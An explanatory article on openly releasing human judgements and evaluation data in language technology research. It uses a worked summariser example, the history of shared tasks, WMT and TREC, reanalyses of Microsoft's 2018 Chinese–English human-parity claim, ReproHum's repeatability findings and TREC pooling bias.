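# Open release of human annotations and evaluation data in language technology research

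## What evaluation data contains and why researchers began to share it

Open release of human annotations and evaluation data means publishing the materials researchers use to test language technology, so that people outside the original study can inspect and reuse them. Language technology covers programs that translate, summarise, transcribe or search text, or answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers evaluate these programs by asking people to label, rate or compare texts, and by automatically scoring the programs' outputs against answers that people wrote beforehand. Both methods produce data files, which researchers may publish with their paper or keep to themselves, reporting only a few averages.

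Evaluation data covers everything that goes into or comes out of a test of a language system: the test items (the inputs, such as a sentence to translate), the reference answers, the systems' outputs, the human judgements, the guidelines and the scores. A judgement is one person's label, rating or preference for one output or document. The person who gives it, the annotator, may be a paid crowdworker, a hired expert, a volunteer or one of the paper's authors. Many papers use "rater" or "judge" for the same role.

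### One small evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a research group has two summarisers, A and B, and wants to know which one writes better summaries of news articles. The group picks four articles and runs both systems on each, which gives eight summaries. Three annotators read every article with its two summaries, in random order and without the systems' names, and rate each summary from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). These are their 24 judgements, with invented numbers:

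| Article | A, annotator 1 | A, annotator 2 | A, annotator 3 | B, annotator 1 | B, annotator 2 | B, annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The group's paper will probably report that A scored 3.58 and B scored 3.33. Both averages are correct, but they don't show how the scores varied across articles and annotators. On article 3, two annotators preferred B and the third saw no difference. Annotator 2 gave the two systems the same total. One more article with the same scores as article 3 would have tied the systems at 3.33.

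That reader also cannot find out the inter-annotator agreement, which is the degree to which different people give the same item the same judgement. Annotators 1 and 2 gave identical scores to only three of the eight summaries (38%), but they never differed by more than one point. Annotators 2 and 3 matched on only one summary, largely because annotator 3 is stricter, averaging 2.75 against annotator 2's 4.00.

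Percentages like these also include matches that happen by chance. If the group calls a summary good enough to publish when it scores 4 or more, annotator 1 approves five of the eight summaries and annotator 2 approves seven. They agree on six, or 75%. Two people approving summaries at random at those rates would agree 59% of the time: (5/8 × 7/8) + (3/8 × 1/8). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.75 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value can come from vague guidelines, a careless annotator, or texts on which sensible people differ. Telling these causes apart requires the individual ratings and usually the texts.

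### Reanalysis and repeat studies

Outsiders can carry out a reanalysis of a finished evaluation, computing results again from the released judgements, or a repeat study, collecting new judgements by the original method to see whether they get the same result. The usual terms for these activities, reproducibility and replicability, can mislead because their definitions conflict. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects several that contradict one another. The Association for Computing Machinery says that a second team has reproduced a result if it used the original authors' materials, while another writer whom Belz cites reserves "reproducibility" for getting the same result by different means.

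The two activities call for different files, as the summary study shows.

| File | Contents in the summary study | Use in reanalysis | Use in a repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Four articles | For looking into odd scores | Essential |
| System outputs | Eight summaries | For looking into odd scores | Essential |
| References | Human-written summaries, if the group also scored automatically | For recomputing automatic scores | Only if annotators saw them |
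| Individual judgements | 24 ratings, each with codes for article, system and annotator | Essential | For comparing old ratings with new |
| Annotator information | Recruitment, pay, languages, training | For comparing groups of annotators | Essential for finding similar people |
| Guidelines | Instructions, wording of the scale, rating screen | For interpreting the scores | Essential |
| Analysis code | Script from ratings to averages | Shows exclusions and corrections | Gives new ratings the same treatment |
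| Averages | 3.58 and 3.33 | The figures to check | The figures to compare |

Reanalysis can also answer a question that the original researchers never asked. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) examines verbs such as "give up", whose meaning spreads over several words. It uses data from the yearly WMT translation campaigns, which publish their source sentences, system outputs and human scores. The study identified such verbs in the English sources from 2017 to 2024, collected the translations by each year's top four systems, and compared the human scores of sentences with and without these verbs, which required no new annotators.

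Researchers can also collect new ratings of old outputs. For *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), researchers sampled about 450 segments per system from German–English translations that ten systems had submitted to WMT in 2022, and had crowdworkers judge them with the help of speech. Because this changed the original method, it was a new study of released outputs. The researchers then repeated their own evaluation, which is a repeat study in the strict sense, and found a higher correlation between runs when annotators listened.

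Analysis code matters because results can vary even where no person judges anything. Belz gathered eight scores for one program that grades essays by language learners, all measured in weighted F1, an automatic score from 0 to 1. They ranged from 0.680 to 0.732. Different teams obtained four of them under conditions as close to identical as they could manage, and those four still ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. One researcher got 0.680 on his own machine and 0.722 from the same code inside a container (a packaged copy of a software environment), a difference large enough to be taken for progress in many papers.

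### Degrees of openness

Authors share evaluation data to different degrees. Some papers report only averages, and readers have to trust the rest. Some authors promise the files on request, which works as long as someone replies and can still find them. Others require people to sign an agreement before receiving the files, for instance to use them only for research and not pass them on, and some distributors charge a fee. The most open releases let anyone download the files and include a licence to reuse them in their own work.

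One study can sit at several of these points at once. The group with the two summarisers might release its articles and summaries publicly but keep the 24 ratings private. This practice of sharing test material but not ratings appears early in the field's history.

### Lost trust and the common task

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on machine translation. The US government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related work in ten years, according to *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (National Academies Press). ALPAC (1966) found no shortage of translators and no machine translation of general scientific text in prospect. It cited tests in which people who read raw machine output in physics understood 29% less than readers of a human translation and read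 21% more slowly. It also complained that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation".

One member, John B. Carroll, tried to supply such a measure. He took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences from each. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who could read scientific Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, then rated how much the original added to the translation. No annotator saw two translations of the same sentence. The undergraduates' average intelligibility ratings were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations.

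Carroll's experiment was careful, but only some of its material was published. The government published the passages, and the report prints the averages and a chart of the scores. To save space, the report omits the detailed tables on differences between sentences, passages and annotators. Carroll advised using at least three or four annotators per translation because they varied a little, but readers of the report cannot check how much.

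The committee's findings ended most public funding for machine translation in the United States. Liberman (2010) writes in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech researcher who did most to change the field's habits, that the report persuaded the government to stop. Science (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had translation projects. In a 1969 letter, the committee's chairman, John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, accused speech recognition researchers of living on glamour and deceit, and of building elaborate systems without learning anything definite from them. He wrote, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Liberman thought the letter did even more damage than the report.

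Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, met Pierce's complaint by keeping its training and test material fixed, choosing an automatic score in advance, and comparing algorithms by that score. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, that used the same approach to compare research groups. Every site received the same training material and the same definition of success. A neutral party ran the tests, and the groups then met to explain what they had done. Liberman calls this the common task method. Organised comparisons of this kind, in which many teams run systems on the same test items, are now called shared tasks.

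Funders were first drawn to the method as insurance against fraud, Liberman told the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. A common test set and score also let officials with no expertise in speech see whether this year's systems beat last year's. Those small, regular gains justified steady budgets for decades before any product appeared. Interactive AI Magazine called the method "easy to administer". It also attracted people whom DARPA did not pay, because the task was already defined and the data ready. Many researchers disliked it at first and said that the constant testing sent them back to kindergarten.

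### Data centres, search and translation

Researchers working on a common task need common data, but little was shared in the early 1990s. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, recall that owners guarded their collections or shared them on inconsistent terms. Even the largest companies could not easily afford all the data they needed, and universities risked exclusion. In 1992 DARPA responded by funding the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which it required to support itself afterwards from membership and licence fees. The consortium's data is therefore only partly open, since any organisation can obtain it but must pay and accept the terms. By 2022 its catalogue held more than 900 collections.

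In the same year, Donna Harman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) with Wayne. Harman recounts in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* that researchers on search engines had built shared test collections since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. She complained that groups had made no concerted effort to use the same data and scoring, and that the collections were too small to show how a search engine would behave in practice. The linguistics blog Language Log reprints her complaint in *TREC* (2025). According to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*, the first conference offered two gigabytes of text and 50 search topics, open to groups without DARPA money. The organisers also needed relevance judgements, which are human decisions on whether a document answers a query, and later groups could reuse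 these to score new systems.

Liberman, who helped collect the documents, remembers truckloads of magnetic tapes in incompatible formats and a scramble for the legal right to distribute them. The final collection had 1,077,909 documents, including newswire stories, patents and government notices.

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which ran a yearly public contest for machine translation, added human ratings in 2006. Koehn and Monz had no money to pay annotators, so they asked the competing teams to rate the translations and barred each team from rating its own institution's systems (*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, 2006). Participants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours on the ratings. They saw one sentence at a time with five translations and scored each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the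 meaning survives) and for fluency.

The organisers then put the individual ratings on the web. The *Results* (2006) page of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation offers a file with one line per rating, giving the language pair, annotator number, sentence, system, score and seconds spent. The first ten lines are annotator 1's ratings for German sentence 614. The system coded "upv", which finished last in German to English, received 5 for fluency and 2 for adequacy, meaning that its English was flawless but conveyed little of the original meaning. The printed averages show only that upv was poor on both measures.

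The annotator numbers matter too, because some annotators scored more harshly than others. Their average fluency scores ranged from 2.33 to 3.67. Koehn and Monz corrected for this by subtracting the annotator's average on that sentence from each rating. They did not test whether the correction improved agreement, but anyone with the file can try a different correction. Data like this, in which each judgement is published separately with a code for the person who gave it, is called annotator-level data.

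The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) continued to share its evaluation data. Its *Shared Task* (2008) page lists the system outputs, sources and references alongside the human judgements, and its *Shared Task* (2009) page describes an anonymised number for each annotator. The 2026 release is much larger. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 rated items from 48 systems, on which annotators marked 561,481 stretches of text as minor or major errors. That paper's own translations were among those rated, and its figures come from two independently written programs run on the raw files.

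### Why ratings lagged behind test data

Speech recognition, where the common task began, hardly needed human ratings. Once a person has transcribed a recording, a program can count any system's errors against that transcript. A rating applies only to the output that was rated, so a new translation system, whose translations differ from earlier ones, needs new ratings. Researchers could therefore use a test set with reference answers to evaluate every later system, while the ratings a funder paid for covered only systems that were soon out of date.

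Cost also encouraged sharing. Koehn and Monz wrote that human evaluation takes so much time that it is too expensive to do often. Their volunteers' ratings separated only about half of the pairs of competing systems with statistical confidence. BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, separated three quarters, partly because it was computed on 3,064 sentences, while people had supplied 300 to 400 judgements per system.

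Ratings from different groups of annotators are also hard to compare. In 2006 the English–German systems scored half as high on BLEU as the English–French ones but received better human ratings, because different people had rated the two languages. Anyone who downloads such ratings without the guidelines and annotator codes can easily misread them. Storage was no obstacle to sharing, since the 2008 ratings take up 199 kilobytes, compared with 48 megabytes for the full set of system outputs and reference files.

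### When one test stands for a general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known critique of the common task habit. It defines a benchmark as a dataset with a metric that a research community adopts for comparing methods. DARPA's tasks were narrow, so one could ask whether a speech test resembled the job of transcribing speech. Later benchmarks were still contests, but they were no longer tied to a narrow job. GLUE, a set of English tests from 2018, stands for "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and researchers came to treat a high score on it as progress towards understanding language.

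Raji and colleagues object that nothing in GLUE's construction supports reading a high score as evidence of general language understanding. Its makers collected about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and room for improvement. Raji and colleagues count eight main tasks, which cover single sentences, paraphrase and inference in one language, with no systematic map of the skills that understanding requires. A high score therefore shows that a system does well across those tasks, but not that it understands language in general. Psychologists and statisticians call this gap a failure of construct validity. The inflated reading also has commercial uses. In January 2021, Microsoft presented a model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, as a milestone toward general AI. Researchers still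 cite the critique, including in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

Liberman's history offers the best defense of shared tests. Small gains on fixed tests accumulated over several decades until speech recognition and machine translation worked in many applications, without any major breakthrough and against the expectations of well-informed people. This is strong evidence for using the method on narrow tasks, which Raji and colleagues already accept. It does little to support claims about general language understanding, so their objection to those claims stands.

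Publishing test data helps a benchmark become dominant, because a field converges most easily on a free test with a single score. But the remedies that Raji and colleagues propose also depend on published files. They want researchers to study the errors in systems' outputs, which requires access to those outputs, and to break results down by the kind of input or the group of people affected, which requires a score for every test item. A leaderboard that publishes only averages provides neither the outputs nor the item scores.

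## Checking a published result against its released judgements

Anyone who downloads a study's outputs and ratings can check its result in stages. The easiest is to recompute the published averages. In the invented summary study, the 24 ratings yield the published averages of 3.58 for system A and 3.33 for system B. If they didn't, the likely causes would be a typing error, a bug in the group's script, or ratings that the group discarded without reporting it. A match shows only that the group calculated the averages correctly.

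The checker can then test whether A's lead might be luck. On the three annotators' averages, A leads by 0.33 on article 1, 0.67 on article 2 and 1.00 on article 4, and trails by 1.00 on article 3, for an average lead of 0.25. If the systems were equally good, chance alone would decide the sign of each difference. Four articles allow 16 combinations of signs, and 12 of them give an average gap of at least 0.25 in either direction. Equally good systems would therefore show a gap this large three times in four (p = 0.75), and researchers usually call a difference significant only when p is below 0.05. The test assumes that the four articles are a fair sample of news and that the ratings measure quality.

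The next step is to vary the analysis. Without annotator 3 the gap shrinks to 0.13, without annotator 2 it grows to 0.38, and without article 4 it vanishes. The checker can also correct for strict annotators or split the items by type. A conclusion that holds under all these variations does not depend on one analyst's choices. But every variation uses the same people's answers to the same question, so none can reveal an error that all of them overlooked. Finding such an error requires showing the outputs to new annotators, ideally under better conditions, which is the expensive stage.

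### Microsoft's claim of human parity

The best-known check of this kind concerns *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to the machine's translations and to human ones. Any weakness in the evaluation that makes differences between translations harder to detect therefore makes a finding of parity more likely.

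Hassan and colleagues used the Chinese–English news test from the 2017 WMT campaign, which has 2,001 sentences. Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately it conveyed the meaning. They rated nine sets of translations, including three from Microsoft's research systems and one that a translation company produced from scratch. The best research system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 and the company's human translation 68.5. The team claimed parity only for this kind of text and language pair.

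As a precaution, they also ran the evaluation six times, three times on one set of sentences with nearly the same annotators and once on each of three other sets. Combo-6 tied with the human translation every time. But their printed tables show that, after correction for each annotator's habits, the human translation scored higher than Combo-6 in five of the six rounds, including all three on the other sets. The headline figures pooled only the three rounds on the first set.

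Microsoft then published the translations and every individual score, with anonymous codes for annotator, sentence and system and the time each rating took.

### What the released ratings revealed

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recomputed the averages from these files and got the same 69.0 and 68.5. They then sorted the sentences by original language. To save money, WMT had used one test set for both directions of translation. Half of its Chinese sentences came from Chinese news, and the other half were human translations of English news, which Microsoft's system was translating back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

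| Language of the original | Sentences rated | Human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Combo-6's half-point lead thus combined a 2.8-point deficit on real Chinese news with a 3.8-point lead on text that had started out in English.

The same recount showed that the result rested on ratings of only 181 sentences. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 assessments per system, but some were repeat judgements for quality control, and the remaining 1,629 consisted of nine ratings per sentence. Rating the same sentence repeatedly gives little information about how well a system translates other sentences. Graham and colleagues calculated that, for a gap about as large as the one between the human translation and another Microsoft system, Combo-5, a test on 110 sentences would find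 a significant difference only about a third of the time. Finding one 80% of the time, the customary standard, would take about 385 sentences. With 92 sentences, a tie was the likely outcome even if the human translation was better.

A year earlier, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had analysed the released ratings differently. They pooled the scores and fitted a regression that allowed for sentence length and for differences between annotators and between sentences. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100. The p-value for that lead was 0.06 when the model covered all the ratings and below the usual 0.05 threshold when they fitted it to the Chinese originals alone. Both models are defensible, so the old ratings favoured the human translators but didn't settle the matter.

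A reanalysis relies on the original judgements, but it can still reveal some of their flaws. Here, sorting the scores exposed both the unsuitable half of the test set and the small number of sentences. Repeating the study would not have helped, since Microsoft had already done so with the same design and kept getting the same tie.

Readers can use released ratings to check the arithmetic and find weak analysis, but they need new judgements to test for errors that the original annotators could not see. Microsoft's crowdworkers rated isolated sentences in random order. In one six-sentence article about an app, Combo-6 translated the app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". An annotator who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency, so nobody marked the system down for it.

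### New ratings of the same translations

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience to compare Microsoft's released human translations with those of its Combo-6 system. The comparison included only articles first written in Chinese, and the two versions were shown side by side. Four translators chose the version that better expressed the meaning of the source, and four others, who did not see the source, chose the better English. Each translator judged some isolated sentences and some whole articles.

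On isolated sentences, the translators judging meaning chose Combo-6 50% of the time and the human translation 41%, which is not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose Combo-6 37% of the time and the human translation 52%, which is significant. The translators judging the English preferred the human version in both settings. So even with professional raters and genuine Chinese text, a significant preference on meaning appeared only when the translators saw whole articles.

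Toral and colleagues also collected new rankings. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked Microsoft's output, the human translation and Google Translate's output on sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring source sentences in view. The human translation ranked clearly first on text originally written in Chinese and tied with Microsoft's output on text originally written in English. The professionals saw a wider gap between the two than the researchers did and agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 against the researchers' 0.13, although both values are low.

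Graham and colleagues criticised both studies for having few judges and low agreement, and Läubli's for using only 55 articles, too few to detect modest differences. The small sample would be a serious problem if the result had been a tie, but it matters less because the study found a significant preference. Graham's group ran the evaluation again with crowdworkers and a 0-to-100 scale, as Microsoft had done, but used about 900 sentences originally written in Chinese and showed them in article order.

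| Study | Raters | Material | Human translation against Microsoft's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toral and colleagues | 2 professionals, 3 bilingual researchers | 299 sentences of Chinese origin, in order | Human significantly better |
| Läubli and colleagues, meaning | 4 professionals | Isolated sentences | No significant difference |
| Läubli and colleagues, meaning | 4 professionals | Whole articles | Human preferred, 52% to 37% |
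| Graham and colleagues | Crowdworkers who passed quality checks | About 900 sentences, in order | Human significantly better, 80.3 to 76.5 |

All three teams concluded that the system had not matched the human translators on this test. Graham and colleagues added that this result can't be generalized to machine translation as a whole, and it certainly can't be applied to systems built since.

For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), members of the Toral and Läubli teams ordered a second human translation from another company, which edited it heavily for fluent English. A bilingual team member then checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them, and found errors in 81 sentences of Microsoft's human translation, 103 of the new one and 118 of Combo-6's. Professional translators judging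 meaning showed no significant preference between the new human translation and Combo-6, even on whole articles. A claim of parity therefore depends on which human translation the machine has to match. If Microsoft had hired the second company, its claim about accuracy would have been much harder to overturn.

Toral and colleagues acknowledged that none of these checks could have happened without Microsoft's files. They also offered to examine any other developer's claims in the same way, naming Google and SDL, a translation company that had announced it had "cracked" Russian-to-English translation. The episode shows why a company might hesitate to release such files. Microsoft was publicly corrected within months because it did so, while critics have nothing to check when a developer publishes only a press release.

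### Professional translators reorder a contest

The Microsoft dispute concerned one system, but Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked in *Experts, Errors, and Context* whether the same weaknesses affected a whole contest. They took the released outputs of the top systems in WMT's 2020 news task, for English–German and Chinese–English, and added the human reference translations as additional entries. Six professional translators per language pair rated the translations with the whole document in view, and three of them rated each segment (usually a sentence).

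The translators marked each error and its severity instead of giving overall scores, following a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Lower scores are better: a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation slip 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A sentence with one major and two minor errors therefore scores 7.

| Entry | Language pair | Rank at WMT 2020 | Rank by professionals' error marking |
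|---|---|---|---|
| Human-P (a paraphrased reference) | English–German | 10 | 3 |
| OPPO | English–German | 2 | 5 |
| Human-B | Chinese–English | 9 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | Chinese–English | 1 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | Chinese–English | 2 | 9 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation system. For Chinese–English, their ranking was negatively correlated with the official one. For English–German, the best machine system scored 2.02 error points per segment, while the human translations scored between 0.75 and 1.41.

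Several things had changed at once, including the raters and the scoring method. For Chinese–English the basis of comparison had also changed, because WMT's crowdworkers had compared each translation with an English reference rather than with the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues separated some of these changes by having crowdworkers and another group of professionals rate the same outputs on a plain scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese–English the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and Human-B seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top and ordered the systems much as the error-marking translators had. Expertise therefore accounts for much of the difference, and for more of it than the error-marking scheme does.

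Freitag and colleagues chose to treat the error marks of six professional translators per language pair as the "platinum standard". Because they released more than 100,000 segment ratings, others can test that choice, for example by changing the weight of a major error or leaving out the strictest translator. They also used the ratings to simulate smaller evaluations, and estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

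### When the files are missing

Most published evaluations do not come with files like Microsoft's. ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz and colleagues in Dublin and Aberdeen, set out to have laboratories repeat a selection of earlier human evaluations, but first had to find some that could be repeated. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search. The team began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022, drawn from the main conference and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They kept 116 after dropping papers with no new human evaluation of system outputs, six that would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat, and nine that needed specialists such as doctors or ran over a long period.

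Only about 5% of these gave enough public information to attempt a repeat. For the rest, the team wrote to the authors up to three times, and ended up with the details for 20 papers, or 17%. The companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), reports that 13% had low enough barriers and enough obtainable information. To check whether its selection had skewed the results, the team also drew 20 papers at random from a larger pool and used only public material. The table compares those with the 20 papers whose authors had helped.

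| Detail of the experiment | Clear from public material (26 experiments) | Clear with authors' help (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, language, quality judged | 26 | 28 |
| Type of annotator | 14 | 26 |
| Number of annotators | 14 | 23 |
| Definitions of the quality shown to annotators | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions shown to annotators | 3 | 23 |
| Whether annotators had a training session | 1 | 24 |

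Papers usually name the dataset but leave out what the annotators read on their screens. Even with the authors' help, the number of people who took part remained unclear in five of 28 experiments. Researchers rarely admit to such gaps. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that authors declare in their own papers, found that 1.13% of papers declared a reproducibility gap.

After getting the files, ReproHum found that all but one of the experiments it had selected had flaws serious enough to make a repeat questionable, such as reporting mistakes, errors in scripts, and researchers intervening by hand during a live experiment. Faithful repeats would have carried those flaws forward, so the project decided instead to standardise each experiment first and then have it repeated twice. A reanalysis can catch a faulty script, but only if researchers release both the script and the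 ratings.

### How far repeated results differ

When a repeat study does go ahead, its scores never match the originals exactly, and researchers need a way to express the gap. Belz adapted one from metrology, the science of measurement. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a set of results as a percentage of their mean. A version for small samples, written CV*, is

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

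where n is the number of results, m their mean, and s* the standard deviation after a correction for small samples. With only two results, the correction means dividing the ordinary sample standard deviation by 0.798.

Suppose another group repeats the summary study and system A averages 3.20 instead of 3.58. Ratings start at 1, so subtracting 1 from each average makes the scale start at zero and gives 2.58 and 2.20. Their mean is 2.39 and their standard deviation is 0.269. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.798 gives an s* of 0.337. Dividing s* by the mean gives 0.141, and multiplying that by 1.125 and by 100 gives a CV* of 15.9. Without the subtraction, CV* would be 11.2, which would make the two results look closer than they are. For two results, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean.

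CV* does not measure which system won. If system B goes from 3.33 to 3.40 in the same repeat, its CV* is only about 3, yet B now beats A and the original conclusion no longer holds. Stricter annotators can also lower every score, which raises CV*, without changing the order of the systems. A repeat study therefore has to report both how much the scores changed and how the systems rank.

Belz and colleagues collected both for repeat studies from three shared tasks held between 2020 and 2022. In one study, Mille and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which 20 people read texts and identified the stance each one took. The CV* for their accuracy was 6.11, and for the same people's ratings of clarity and fluency it was between 12 and 18. In another, Richter and colleagues repeated a study by Qader and colleagues, also with 19 evaluators, and got a CV* of 34.04 for how well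 texts covered the required information. The highest value, 72.34, came from a study of how strongly people preferred one text to another, which had 11 evaluators instead of the original 25. The simplest judgements had the lowest CV*, meaning they repeated most closely. No repeat study reproduced the original order of the systems on every quality it measured, although three individual comparisons did keep the order.

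These studies are few and small, but not all of the later ones have disappointed. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a human evaluation of a program that detects translation errors, with help from the original authors. Among those who helped was Rico Sennrich, who had relied on Microsoft's files in the parity dispute. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeated an evaluation of machine-written explanations for fact checks. Because the original raw results were available, the new team could reanalyse the old judgements alongside its own, and both sets supported the published findings.

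## Scoring a new system with judgements collected for earlier ones

Researchers can use released judgements to score a system built after people made them, but only if the system returns something that people have already judged. Search engines often do, because they pick documents from a fixed collection. If people judged that an article answers a query, that judgement applies to every engine that returns the article for that query, even one built twenty years later. A translation system writes its own text, which needs new ratings unless it matches an already rated output word for word. Such matches are common for one-word answers and rare for paragraphs.

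### Pooling

The first test collections for search were so small that people could judge every document for every query. By 1999 the collection for the eighth TREC conference, TREC-8, held about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, and judging everything would have taken more than 26 million decisions. TREC instead uses a form of sampling called pooling, which Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe with the TREC-8 figures:

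1. NIST gives every team the documents and 50 topics. A topic is a query with a description of what the searcher wants and a note on what counts as relevant.
2. Each team runs its search engine on the topics and submits ranked lists of documents, called runs. For TREC-8, 41 teams submitted 129 runs.
3. For each topic, NIST merges the top 100 documents from a selection of runs (71 for TREC-8) and removes duplicates. The result is the topic's pool. The engines found many of the same documents, so the pools held between 1,046 and 2,992 documents instead of the possible 7,100.
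4. An assessor, which is TREC's word for an annotator, reads the whole pool and marks each document relevant or not relevant without knowing which system found it.
5. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

The assessors judged 86,830 pairs of topic and document, only 0.3% of those possible, and found 4,728 relevant documents. Pooling assumes that if enough good and varied engines contribute their best results, together they will miss few relevant documents.

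### What an unjudged document does to a score

Suppose a new search engine is tested after the pool has closed. Of its top five documents for one topic, the assessor judged two relevant and one not relevant, and nobody has judged the other two. The engine's precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, depends on how the researcher treats the two unjudged documents.

| Treatment of the two unjudged documents | Calculation | Precision |
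|---|---|---|
| Count both as not relevant (TREC's rule) | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| Judge them and find both relevant | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| Drop them from the list | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |

For an older engine that contributed to the pool, the assessor has judged all five documents and found three relevant, so its precision is 0.60. Under TREC's rule the new engine scores lower, although it may be better. If the researcher drops the unjudged documents, the new engine scores higher, even if both of those documents are irrelevant. Dropping them assumes that they are relevant as often as the judged ones, which is doubtful for documents that no pooled engine ranked highly. Without new judgements, a researcher can say only that the new engine's precision is between 0.40 and 0.80.

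An engine that resembles the old ones will return mostly judged documents and lose little, but one that works in a new way will lose more. If every engine in the pool looked for the query's own words, a new engine that matches meaning could answer a query about heart attacks with an article that mentions only "myocardial infarction", and that article would be scored as a mistake because nobody had judged it.

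### How much newcomers lose

Justin Zobel estimated the penalty without hiring assessors. He took each run that had contributed to the pool, deleted the relevant documents that only this run had contributed, and scored the run again as if it had arrived late. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that its figures for recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, were too high. An engine that finds 40 of 80 known relevant documents has a measured recall of 50%, but if the assessors missed another 20 and the engine found none of them, its true recall is 40%. NIST's *Incompleteness*, a slide on his study, gives a reason why the comparisons could still be reliable: the missing relevant documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, though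 very unevenly across topics.

Later researchers made the test stricter by deleting the documents that only a given team had found, because runs from the same team tend to overlap. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) collects the results.

| Collection | Unique finds deleted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | One run's | 2.2% |
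| TREC-5 | One run's | 0.5% |
| TREC-8 | One team's | 0.8% |
| TREC-9, web pages | One team's | 1.1% |
| TREC-8, cross-language search | One team's | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001, cross-language search | One team's | 8.0% |

Scores shift by one or two per cent when NIST changes the assessors or the topics, so researchers treat the first four results as noise. More caution is needed with the cross-language collections, especially when an engine ranks many unjudged documents near the top.

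An average can also hide a large loss for one engine. Buckley and colleagues found such a case in a 2005 collection of about a million news stories, whose pool took the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. One run used relevant documents from an older collection to build long queries. It contributed 405 relevant documents that no other run had found, a record share for TREC's main collections. The researchers scored it by mean average precision (MAP), which takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, or zero if the run missed it, and averages over documents and topics. If the run had been left out of the pool, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, almost a quarter lower. The next largest loss was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%.

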